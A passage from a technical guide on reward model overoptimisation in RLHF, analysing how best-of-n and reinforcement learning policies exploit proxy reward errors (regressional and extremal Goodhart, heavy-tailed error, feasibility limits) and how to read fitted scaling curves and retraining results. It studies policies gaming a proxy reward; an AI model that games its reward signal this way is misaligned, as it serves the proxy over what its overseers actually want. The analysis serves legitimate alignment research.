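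To reduce this error, Gao and colleagues draw one large pool of N responses and average over every subset of size n. The response with the i-th lowest proxy score is picked in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's gold score by this share and summing the results gives the exact average for the pool.

The straight line is a deliberately restrictive prediction. Gui and colleagues use a more flexible one, which starts from Q(u), the average gold score of responses at percentile u of the proxy's ranking for their prompt. The expected gold score of the best-of-n pick is:

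V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

This is the average of Q under the same density that gives the KL formula. It holds for any kind of proxy error, so a correct prediction from the full curve is not evidence of a regressional effect. The curve helps locate a miss because it shows which percentiles lower the gold score. At n = 64, nearly half of the picks come from the top 1% of the ranking. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool, since 100 responses per prompt give almost no information about the top 0.1%, where most best-of-1,000 picks lie.

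Before attributing a miss to some other effect, the experimenter can use a simulation to check whether the distribution of gold scores explains it. The experimenter fits the proxy scores as a multiple of the real gold scores plus a remainder, replaces the remainder with independent normal noise of the same variance, and runs best-of-n on the simulated proxy. The simulation keeps any long tail of bad responses, so it reproduces the flattening that a straight line would not capture. If the measured gold score is still clearly lower than the simulated one, independent normal noise doesn't account for the difference, and the experimenter should treat it as something other than the regressional effect described here. With a slope of 2/3 and a simulated score of 2.6, for example, a measured score of 2.1 leaves about 0.5 to explain.

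The same line gives a weaker test of reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can produce responses that the initial policy would hardly ever write. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but later peaked at a higher gold score. A single slope estimated from the initial policy can't predict both results.

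## Find out why the gold score falls

Independent normal noise can make the gold score lag behind the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall in their gold curves to extremal Goodhart. The gold score can also rise and then fall if proxy error takes extreme values unusually often, or if the policy reaches a limit on what it can write.

### The argument for extremal Goodhart

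The argument is that the proxy's scores become a weaker guide to the gold scores as optimisation moves the policy's responses away from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy may learn to reward length even when extra words no longer help. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

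Their evidence for this explanation is indirect. The term that bends the gold curve downwards was smaller for larger proxies, which they interpreted as greater robustness. They didn't report whether the proxies were less accurate on the responses that optimisation favoured, or how unusual those responses were.

Best-of-n complicates the argument, because its gold scores also fell even though it samples only from the initial policy. That policy also generated the proxy's training examples, so the picks come from the same source as those examples, though they can be rarer. At n = 60,000, the largest value in the 2022 experiment, each pick is the response the proxy scored highest out of 60,000 for its prompt. The proxy's training set contained at most 180,000 responses across all prompts, so few of those were that extreme.

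### A proxy that is too simple

A small example shows how extremal Goodhart can make the gold score fall under best-of-n. Give each response two features, the quality of its content, q, and its length, l. Both are independent standard normal variables across the initial policy's responses, so l = 1 means one standard deviation longer than average. The gold score is:

gold = q + l − 0.5·l²

For a given quality, the gold score rises with length up to l = 1 and then falls. A response with l = 2 scores the same as one of average length, and a response with l = 3 scores 1.5 points less than either.

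Suppose the proxy can only be a weighted sum of q and l plus a constant. Even with unlimited labels, the best fit to the gold scores is q + l − 0.5, because the l² term is uncorrelated with both features. On ordinary responses, this proxy's correlation with the gold score is 0.89, higher than the 0.82 of the noisy proxy in the previous section, whose gold score never fell.

To find the expected gold score when q + l equals some value u, note that the two features contribute equally on average, so l averages u/2. Its remaining variance is 1/2, which makes the average of l² equal to u²/4 + 1/2. Therefore:

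expected gold = u − u²/8 − 0.25

This peaks at 1.75 when u = 4 and is down to 1.25 when u = 6. The averages for best-of-n follow from the same formula:

| n | Average q + l of the pick | Average gold score of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 1.68 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 1.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 0.70 |

The gold score peaks at an n of about 300, then falls. The fall is a case of model insufficiency, because one formula gives the gold score for every response and the proxy is too simple to match it. Training the proxy on comparisons instead of scores would change its weights somewhat, but any linear proxy that rewards length would eventually select responses that are too long.

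### Too few labels on long responses

A proxy that could represent the curve can fail in the same way if its labels don't cover long responses. Suppose the proxy has the form q + l − c·l², training has to find c, whose correct value is 0.5, and the labelled responses have l spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. In that range, a proxy with c = 0.1 differs from the gold score by at most 0.1. The proxy and the gold score rank the two responses differently in only about 1% of comparisons, so a set of 100 hard labels has roughly a 40% chance of containing no evidence against c = 0.1.

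The mistake matters once a policy can vary the length of its output. With c = 0.1, the proxy score is highest at l = 5, where length adds 2.5 points to the proxy score but takes 7.5 off the gold score.

A few labels on responses with l near 3 would expose the error, because the proxy adds 2.1 points for length there while the gold model deducts 1.5. When l is normally distributed, only about one response in 740 is that long, so 1,000 comparisons of two responses each would contain about three. More labels would eventually correct this proxy but could not correct the linear one.

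### Independent error with a heavy tail

The first rival explanation still assumes that proxy error is independent of the gold score, but not that the error is normally distributed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as when that probability is 1/x³.

A response can get a very high proxy score from a high gold score, a large error, or some of both. If the gold score and the error are both normally distributed, the most likely explanation is some of both, because one extreme value is much less likely than two moderately high ones. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, the most likely explanation is a huge error, and the response's gold score is probably ordinary.

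In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results about keeping only responses whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the gold score and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense), and the gold score has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected gold score returns to its starting value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy ends up no worse than it started. If the error's tail is instead lighter than exponential and the gold score has no upper limit, the expected gold score grows without limit.

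The intermediate case is an exponential tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that if the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises and then levels off. With an average error of 0.2, it levels off at about 0.81.

When they replaced the exponential error with a power-law error, the goal rose, fell and returned to its starting average. This happens because the average size of power-law errors above a given value grows in proportion to that value. Responses with lower goal values need larger errors to pass a high threshold, so the ones that pass exceed it by more on average. Raising the threshold therefore removes the better responses first. By their rough calculation, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99.

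Kwa and colleagues also showed that a limit on KL distance doesn't prevent the problem. Suppose the probability that the proxy score exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. The initial policy then scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses has an average score about 15 points higher, at a KL distance of only 0.15 nats. If a policy instead scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average still rises by about 15, but the KL distance drops to 0.0003 nats. If the proxy score followed a standard normal distribution, raising its average by 15 would take at least 112.5 nats. The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think a less extreme outcome is more likely when the KL penalty is a fixed multiple of the distance.

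They then simulated best-of-n with independent gold scores and errors, for n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the gold score kept rising. They also tried three heavy-tailed error distributions with each of two gold distributions, and in five of the six combinations the gold score peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has even heavier tails, the gold score never rose significantly.

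Independent heavy-tailed error could therefore make the gold score rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues observed, without any extremal effect. The decline would be regressional, because selecting for a high proxy score would amount to selecting for error. Their formula for the expected gold score doesn't cover this kind of error.

### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normally distributed. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were too.

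Sampling rarely finds the most extreme responses, so they also used a search algorithm to look for text that Starling would score highly. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. The theorem, by contrast, describes unlimited gains with very little KL divergence.

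These measurements make the heavy-tail explanation less likely, but they don't rule it out for the 2022 experiment. Without a gold model to compare with, Kwa and colleagues could measure only proxy scores, not proxy errors, and a better search might have found higher scores. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested. Someone running a gold reward model experiment can measure the errors directly by subtracting gold scores from proxy scores, then examine the largest errors for each prompt.

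Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They therefore had to create heavy tails to study them, which they did by raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the transformed scores. When training used a KL penalty, the gold score, which came from a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed.

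This transformation never changes which of two responses the proxy prefers, so best-of-n would pick the same responses with or without it. The collapse must therefore come from how reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, which doesn't help explain a decline under best-of-n.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average proxy score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n for a family of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart in these cases. But their bound applies only to the proxy score. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, the expected gold score can still return to its starting value while the proxy score grows slowly.

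### Light-tailed error can also reverse the gold score

If the error is light-tailed and the gold score still falls, the next assumption to question is that the two are independent. Kwa and colleagues think the 2022 decline came from dependence between error and gold score, because optimising for high proxy error may also produce features that lower the gold score. The quadratic example has this dependence. Its proxy error, 0.5·(l² − 1), has an exponential tail and so is not heavy-tailed, but it is largest for the very long responses that the gold model penalises.

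Error can also depend on the gold score through its spread. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied questions with right and wrong answers, so the true score is either 1 or 0. Suppose the proxy's scores are normally distributed within each group. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a small n, the difference in averages matters most and accuracy improves. With a large n, the highest score probably belongs to a wrong answer, and accuracy tends to zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly:

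n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, this happens at about 23 draws. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it takes about 3,000. An experiment that stops at 1,000 draws would show overoptimisation in the first case and steady improvement in the second, even though both proxies have the same kind of error.

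The team used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Best-of-n accuracy fell at large n in some of these settings, so the pattern occurs with real reward models as well as in the team's simulations with normally distributed scores.

Dependence between the goal and the proxy's error doesn't always cause a decline. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a goal and an error that are jointly normal but correlated. Selecting on the proxy still raises the goal without limit, provided the goal has a larger variance than the error. In any jointly normal model, the expected goal is a straight-line function of the proxy score, so a rise followed by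 a fall requires a different kind of dependence.

Their second example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. Selection then drives the goal towards zero, its lowest possible value, and a lighter error tail makes this happen faster. So a lighter tail doesn't guarantee a better result when error and goal are dependent. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 4 if the error's density falls as the third power, and by 16 if it falls as the fifth.

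It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every gold score either. Kwa and colleagues start with a standard normal gold score and an independent normal error with a variance of 4, and the expected gold score grows without limit as selection on the proxy increases. They then remove the error from responses whose gold score is below −1 or above 1. This makes the proxy more accurate, but almost all the highest proxy scores now go to mediocre responses with large errors. They give zero as the limit of the expected gold score. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better of these mediocre responses need slightly less error to reach a high proxy score. With either limit, the expected gold score no longer grows indefinitely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal but a heavier tail where the goal is lower.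 Selection then pushes the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity.

### Compare the gold score with its starting level

Independent heavy-tailed error can return the expected gold score to its starting level but can't push the score any lower. If the expected score falls below that level, an experimenter can conclude that the error is dependent without measuring tails.

For one prompt and a response from the initial policy, let G be the gold score, E the error and P = G + E the proxy score. Suppose optimisation multiplies the probability of each response by a weight w(P), which averages 1 and never decreases as P rises. The new mean gold score is the average of G·w(G + E) over the initial policy's responses.

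Hold the error at some value e and draw two gold scores, g and g′. The higher one gets at least as much weight as the other, so:

(g − g′) × (w(g + e) − w(g′ + e)) ≥ 0

Averaged over all such pairs, this means that gold score and weight have a covariance of at least zero when the error is e. If G and E are independent, the gold scores have the same distribution whatever the value of e. We can therefore average over e as well, which gives:

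average of G·w(G + E) ≥ average of G

The left side is the mean gold score after optimisation, and the right side is the mean before it. The proof makes no assumption about tails and needs only finite averages. If the result holds for each prompt, it also holds for the average over prompts.

Best-of-n is a reweighting of this kind. It multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u of the proxy's ranking by n·u^(n−1), which increases with u. Keeping only responses above a threshold is another example, as is the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues explain that this solution multiplies each response's initial probability by an exponential function of its proxy score.

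If the mean gold score under best-of-n falls below its starting value by more than sampling error can explain, the proxy error must depend on the gold score for at least some prompts. Rescaling the proxy can't remove this dependence, because best-of-n uses only the proxy's ranking of responses. More specifically, the same proof shows that for some prompt and some proxy score, a better response must be less likely than a worse one to exceed that score.

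The test works in only one direction, because a gold score that declines but stays above its starting level is compatible with either independent or dependent error. The quadratic example has dependent error, and its gold score starts to decline at an n of about 300, but it doesn't fall below the starting level of −0.5 until n reaches about 200 million.

A gold score that falls below its starting value doesn't prove extremal Goodhart either. In the example from Yano and colleagues, the larger spread among wrong answers already exists in ordinary responses, and best-of-n only makes its effect on the top scores visible. To establish an extremal effect, the experimenter also has to show that the relation between proxy and gold in the selected region differs from what the ordinary responses would predict.

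Reinforcement learning may not simply reweight the initial policy's responses by proxy score. Training might converge on one response with a gold score of −1 and an error of 3, because its proxy score of 2 is above average. The gold score would then fall below its starting value even if error and gold were independent across the initial policy's responses. A reweighting by proxy score couldn't single out that response, because it would give every response with a proxy score of 2 or more at least as much weight. An experimenter who sees a trained policy's gold score fall below its starting value should therefore run best-of-n with the same proxy before drawing a conclusion about the proxy's errors.

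On most of the charts from Gao and colleagues, the initial policy scores zero, so the test is whether a best-of-n gold curve drops below zero. One comparison of two policy sizes shows reinforcement learning runs from different starting levels, but Gao and colleagues also provide a version where both start at zero. Their own argument relies on the decline, not the starting level.

By the fitted formulas, the gold score returns to its starting value of zero at four times the KL distance of its peak for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The longest best-of-n run reached about 10 nats, so by the best-of-n formula the gold score would have ended below its starting value only if it had peaked before 2.5 nats, or about n = 32. Both formulas eventually predict unlimited losses, which independent error could not cause under best-of-n. However, a prediction beyond the measured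 range isn't evidence that the losses would occur.

### Limits on what the policy can write

The second rival explanation needs neither unfamiliar text nor a heavy tail. Suppose a response can devote space to worked examples, x, or to explanation, y, and a length limit requires x + y to be at most 3. The two scores are:

proxy = 2x + y

gold = x + 2y

The most direct way to raise the proxy score from an empty response is to add two units of examples for each unit of explanation. The response reaches the length limit at x = 2, y = 1, where the proxy score is 5 and the gold score is 4. After that, the proxy score can rise only if examples replace explanation. When only examples are left, the proxy score is 6 and the gold score has dropped to 3.

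The proxy's only error is that it gives the two features the wrong weights. It has no random noise, and the formula for each score stays the same throughout. Without the length limit, this error would slow the growth of the gold score but never reverse it. The gold score can also fall below its starting value. A response that begins with x = 0.5 and y = 1.5 has a gold score of 3.5, which rises to 4.83 at the length limit and then falls to 3.

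*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karwowski and colleagues, analyses this mechanism for sequential decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and the achievable points form a shape with flat faces. The proxy reward and the true reward are both linear over this shape. A policy that climbs the proxy reward moves in a straight line until it reaches a face, then has to turn and move along that face. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the direction in which the true reward increases fastest, the true reward starts to fall.

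In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a proxy that leaves out some of the things people value. When everything valuable competes for limited resources, an optimiser takes resources away from whatever the proxy omits. Gao and colleagues cite this work to support the extremal explanation, and note that its toy environments produce curves very similar to theirs. But competition for resources explains much of the result in that model, so the similarity is at least as much evidence for a feasibility limit as for a failure on unfamiliar responses.

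A feasibility limit can also make the gold score fall under best-of-n. If the initial policy's responses are spread evenly over every allowed combination of x and y, the expected gold score rises to 3.75 at a proxy score of 3, then falls to 3 at the maximum proxy score of 6. Responses near that maximum consist almost entirely of examples. In this case the limit makes proxy error depend on the gold score, so the starting-level test can't distinguish the limit's effect from model insufficiency.

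To help separate the two, an experimenter can raise the maximum response length, keep the proxy fixed and see whether the gold score peaks later and higher, as it would in the example with x and y. In the quadratic example, the expected gold score starts to fall at q + l = 4 however far the limit is raised. Real responses also face limits that no setting can remove, since a short answer can't also be exhaustive. If the peak doesn't move, another kind of feasibility limit could still be the cause.

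## Read the fitted curves with care

Gao and colleagues summarised each gold curve with two coefficients, alpha and beta. They linked alpha to the regressional effect and beta mainly to the extremal one. The fitted curves describe the gold scores well, but the coefficients don't separate the two effects, so an experimenter can't tell which effect a run shows just by fitting a curve.

### The two forms and their peaks

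Let R be the average gold score, with the initial policy at zero, and let d be the square root of the KL distance in nats. The fitted forms, with natural logarithms, are:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This is at d = α/(2β), where the height is α²/(4β). The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is α − β log d − β, so that curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height is βd.

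For example, a best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2 peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gold score of 1.25. A reinforcement learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4 peaks at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.79. In the 2022 paper, the caption to a chart of predicted maximum best-of-n scores gives the formula α/(2β), which is the distance at which the maximum occurs rather than the maximum score.

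Either curve can also be written in terms of its peak. If the peak is at distance D and has height H, then:

best-of-n: R = H(d/D)(2 − d/D)

reinforcement learning: R = H(d/D)(1 − log(d/D))

Alpha and beta therefore contain the same information as the position and height of the peak. Any mechanism that produces the same peak and roughly the same shape will produce the same coefficients.

### How well the forms predict

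The team chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000. The curve predicted the new gold scores well. This is good evidence for the form, because the researchers couldn't have adjusted it to fit data they hadn't collected. But the test is less extreme than the 60-fold increase in n suggests, because the formula uses d, which rose only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

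They also fitted the reinforcement learning form to the early part of each run and compared the resulting curve with the rest. This tests extrapolation too, but it isn't an advance prediction in the same sense, because they chose the form after experimenting with all their scaling data.

Proxy scores were harder to model than gold scores. Under best-of-n they looked almost proportional to d, but they curved slightly and a straight line fitted poorly. The forms used for the gold scores underestimated proxy scores when extrapolated to larger KL distances, for both methods.

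Other experiments have fitted the reinforcement learning form to different quantities. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters directly on preference data, without a separate proxy. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset. The form fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, the kind of curve used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. *RePO* (2025) reports an accurate fit with d redefined as an average reward margin during training, instead of a function of KL distance.

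These results make the formula useful as a description of a rise and fall. They don't show that the logarithm reflects a particular mechanism.

### The proposed reading of alpha and beta

Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores were roughly proportional to d. If independent normal noise were the proxy's only error, the gold score would also be proportional to d, but with a smaller slope. They therefore measure the regressional effect as the proxy's slope minus alpha. They attribute most of beta, which bends the gold curve downwards, to extremal Goodhart.

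A calculation for best-of-n gives some support for this. If gold scores and noise are both normally distributed, the average gold score of the selected sample is a constant times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Dividing that maximum by d gives 1.30 at n = 10 and 1.34 at n = 10,000, so the gold curve is almost a straight line in d. A large positive beta then means that at least one assumption of the normal model is wrong.

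In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that there was no reason to expect Goodhart effects to separate so neatly. Gao, posting as leogao, replied that one could cleanly separate at least the part of the regressional effect caused by noise that satisfies the shrinkage formula's assumptions. He agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry". Even this limited claim is harder to defend when noise occurs together with another error.

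### Adding noise changes beta

The earlier example of a proxy that misjudges length can test the reading. The gold score is q + l − 0.5·l², where q is quality and l is length, and the proxy ranks responses by q + l. The best-of-n form fits the gold gains to within about 0.02 from n = 10 to n = 1,000,000, with α = 2.06 and β = 0.48. The proxy's slope is about 1.89, slightly below α, so the reading correctly implies no regressional effect and a large extremal one.

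If we add independent normal noise to the proxy, with the same variance as q + l, its error about length stays exactly the same, but half the variance of its scores is now noise.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted α | 2.06 | 1.40 |
| Fitted β | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| n at which the gold score peaks | About 300 | About 20,000 |
| Gold gain at the peak | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The noise halves beta because it weakens the selection for length. At a given n, the chosen responses are shorter, so the gold model penalises them less. An experimenter who used beta to measure extremal Goodhart would conclude that the noisier proxy was more robust.

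The proposed measure of the regressional effect doesn't detect the noise either, even though the noise has reduced the gold score at n = 100 from 2.18 to 1.82. Rescaling the noisy proxy by the slope of gold on proxy reduces its slope in d to about 1.34, which is still slightly below alpha, so the measure shows no regressional effect.

A positive β can appear even when the proxy is perfect. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score, which is uniformly distributed with a variance of 1. As n increases, the gold score of the selected response approaches the top of the range and levels off. Fitting the best-of-n form at n = 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 gives α = 1.6 and β = 0.36, with no error larger than about 0.05. The fitted curve peaks at an n of a few hundred and then falls, but the real gold score never falls.

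An experimenter can check for this by selecting on the gold score from the same pool of responses and fitting that curve too. If its beta is also positive, the distribution of gold scores accounts for some of the bend. A ceiling can't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues observed, but it could have contributed to the betas they fitted.

### Alpha for reinforcement learning depends on the unit

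In the best-of-n form, alpha is the slope of the curve at the origin. The reinforcement learning form has no finite slope there, because −log d grows without limit as d approaches zero. When d = 1, the logarithm is zero and R = α, so alpha is the fitted gold score at a KL distance of one nat. Optimisation has already changed the policy somewhat by that point, so alpha includes any harm as well as any benefit.

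Nothing about one nat is special. Measuring KL distance in bits divides the number of nats by log 2, so each value of d becomes 1.20 times as large. Write d = c·d′, where d′ is the distance based on bits and c = √(log 2) = 0.833. Substituting this into the formula gives:

R = d′(α′ − β′ log d′), where α′ = c(α − β log c) and β′ = cβ

The new ratio α′/β′ is α/β − log c. Since log c is −0.18, changing from nats to bits adds 0.18 to α/β, even though the policy and its gold scores haven't changed.

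In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, measured in nats, the alpha term adds 4.48 at the peak and the beta term subtracts 2.69. In bits, these become 4.81 and 3.02. The gold score is 1.79 either way, but the supposed extremal loss is 12% larger in bits. With a unit of about 20 nats, d = 1 at the peak, so the beta term subtracts nothing there.

Switching d from nats to bits can even change the sign of the supposed regressional effect. Suppose that in nats, alpha is 1.00 and the proxy score rises by 1.05 for each unit of d. The difference of 0.05 would indicate a small regressional effect. In bits, the proxy's slope is 0.874 and alpha is 0.894, so the effect becomes negative.

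The best-of-n form doesn't have this problem, because the split between its two terms doesn't depend on the unit of d. If a change of unit divides d by c, it multiplies α by c and β by c², so αd and βd² keep the same values for a given policy. The coefficients can still fail to isolate the effects.

Beta also behaves oddly in the reinforcement learning form. Below one nat, log d is negative, so a larger beta *raises* the predicted gold score, which a coefficient for harm from over-optimisation shouldn't do.

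Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the form probably doesn't hold near the origin. A bound in Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows why. If the initial policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no policy can raise the average by more than:

σ√(2 × KL)

With σ = 1, this limits the gold gain to 1.41d. The example curve exceeds this limit at distances below about 0.13 nats, so no policy could match the curve there.

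The team tried two alternatives with a finite slope of alpha at the origin. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) made extrapolation substantially worse. The other, d(α − βd^γ), needed an extra coefficient, and its best fits had a small gamma. When gamma is small, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the curve is almost the same as the logarithmic one but has very different coefficients. The example curve has α = 1 in the logarithmic formula, yet α = 41, β = 40 and γ = 0.01 in the other formula reproduce it to within about 1% of its peak height from the origin to the peak. The two curves would be hard to distinguish in an experiment.

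### The same proxies under two optimisers

In the 2022 results, alpha varied smoothly with proxy size under best-of-n, but under reinforcement learning the team could use a single alpha for every size and let beta account for the differences. So the way alpha varied from one proxy to another depended on the optimiser, which shouldn't happen if alpha measured noise in the proxy.

This isn't a decisive contradiction, because the regressional measure also includes the proxy's slope, which may vary with size. Reinforcement learning can also reach responses on which the proxy makes different errors. But the reinforcement learning alpha is a score at one nat and the best-of-n alpha is a slope at zero, so a difference between them needn't reflect a difference in the amount of noise.

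Aouad and colleagues compared optimisers more closely by using the same proxies for best-of-n and for exponential tilting, which reweights sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Under both methods, the peak gold score grew linearly with the square root of the log of the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with hard labels, this relationship explained 99% of the variation in both cases. They fitted the peaks instead of alpha and beta, so their result doesn't depend on how a formula divides the curve, but it doesn't cover a policy that learns to write new kinds of response.

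### What the formula predicts about retraining

Developers often collect new labels on the optimised policy's responses and retrain the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit, assuming that the coefficients stay constant and the distances d add up across rounds.

Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k, so its gain is:

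(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

Multiplying by k gives the total:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting a distance d into k equal rounds, with retraining between them, adds βd log k to the gold score from a single round over the same distance. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, stopping at d = 4.48 after one round gives a gold score of 1.79, and dividing that distance into four rounds gives 4.28.

The alpha term is the same for any number of rounds, so the team concluded that retraining would reduce the extremal effect but not the regressional effect. That conclusion depends on the unit of KL distance, because it requires alpha, whose value changes with the unit, to measure the regressional effect. The predicted gain, βd log k, is the same in any unit.

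Their assumption of constant coefficients also rules out a benefit of retraining. A new proxy trained on all the labels so far has more data than the last one, which can reduce regressional error.

The formula also predicts that enough rounds would raise the gold score without limit, even over a fixed distance. As k increases, each round gets shorter and falls within the steep region near the origin, where the form fails. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the result to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. With a quadratic in d, the total after k rounds is αd − βd²/k, which can never exceed αd. Since Rafailov and colleagues found that the two kinds of curve fitted their data about equally well, a good fit to a single round isn't enough to justify the log k prediction.

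### What happened over four rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran the retraining process with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions, and the team trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the policy.

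In the runs that kept all the old labels and restarted from the initial policy each round, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over successive rounds. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The slowdown alone doesn't contradict the formula, because log k also grows more slowly with each round.

The assumption about adding distances fared worse. It describes a policy that continues from where the last round stopped, which was the least successful option. The policy overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to its responses losing variety after prolonged training. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies worked better, but not as well as a complete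 restart.

This wasn't a direct test of the formula, because the formula divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, while Wolf and colleagues gave every round the same long training run. In the first round, the gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats. If a round is long enough to end with a loss, the formula predicts that repeating it will add further losses. A proper test would stop each round early, continue from the resulting policy and compare the total with a single run over the same distance.

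The team also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after giving both the same mean and variance. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at large KL distances, fastest in the first round. This suggests that each new proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses used to train that proxy. But the comparison doesn't track which response got which score, so the proxy and gold models could have identical distributions and still score individual responses differently.

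The experiments with different sets of labels are more informative about the cause. Proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions had no more data than the first proxy, yet they held up much better at large KL distances, although this comparison used four random seeds instead of the usual eight. The improvement must come largely from labelling the kind of response that the optimised policy writes, as the extremal explanation predicts. Keeping the labels from every round raised the gold score further, especially between 50 and 200 nats. That extra gain could come from less noise, better coverage of unusual responses or both, because Wolf and colleagues didn't vary the two separately.

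## Separate too few labels from too small a proxy

Wolf and colleagues got better proxies when they kept the labels from every round, so a shortage of labels must have caused some of the errors. Other errors would remain no matter how many labels an experimenter collected, because the proxy is too small. To tell the two causes apart, the experimenter has to vary the number of labels and the size of the proxy separately.

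### Estimation and approximation error

Let g be the gold score of a response and f the score from the trained proxy. Let f* be the score that the same proxy would give after training on unlimited labels of the same kind. The proxy error then splits into two parts:

f − g = (f − f*) + (f* − g)

More labels would remove the estimation error, f − f*, but only a richer proxy would remove the approximation error, f* − g. Both errors depend on which responses the training set compares. A proxy that can't match the gold model everywhere will fit it more closely on some responses than on others, and training on comparisons of longer responses, for example, would change which ones.

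Either kind of error can make the gold score lag or make it fall:

| | Gold score is lower than it could be but keeps rising | Gold score eventually falls |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | The proxy gives some features slightly wrong weights | The labels include hardly any very long responses |
| Too small a proxy | The proxy can't detect one of the features | The proxy can't represent a penalty for excess length |

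Three of these cases appeared in the earlier linear and quadratic examples. The new one is a feature that the proxy can't detect. Suppose the gold score is q + h, where q and h are independent and normal with variances of 1 and 0.5, and the proxy can detect only q. The best-of-1,000 response has average proxy and gold scores of 3.24, so there is no gap, but selecting on the gold score would have reached 3.97. More labels would not reduce this loss, which isn't strictly a regressional effect because selecting for a high proxy score doesn't also select for proxy error.

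Knowing whether an error comes from too few labels or too small a proxy shows which remedy to try, but it doesn't identify the Goodhart effect. When the gold score falls, either source could have led to extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency.

### A grid of runs

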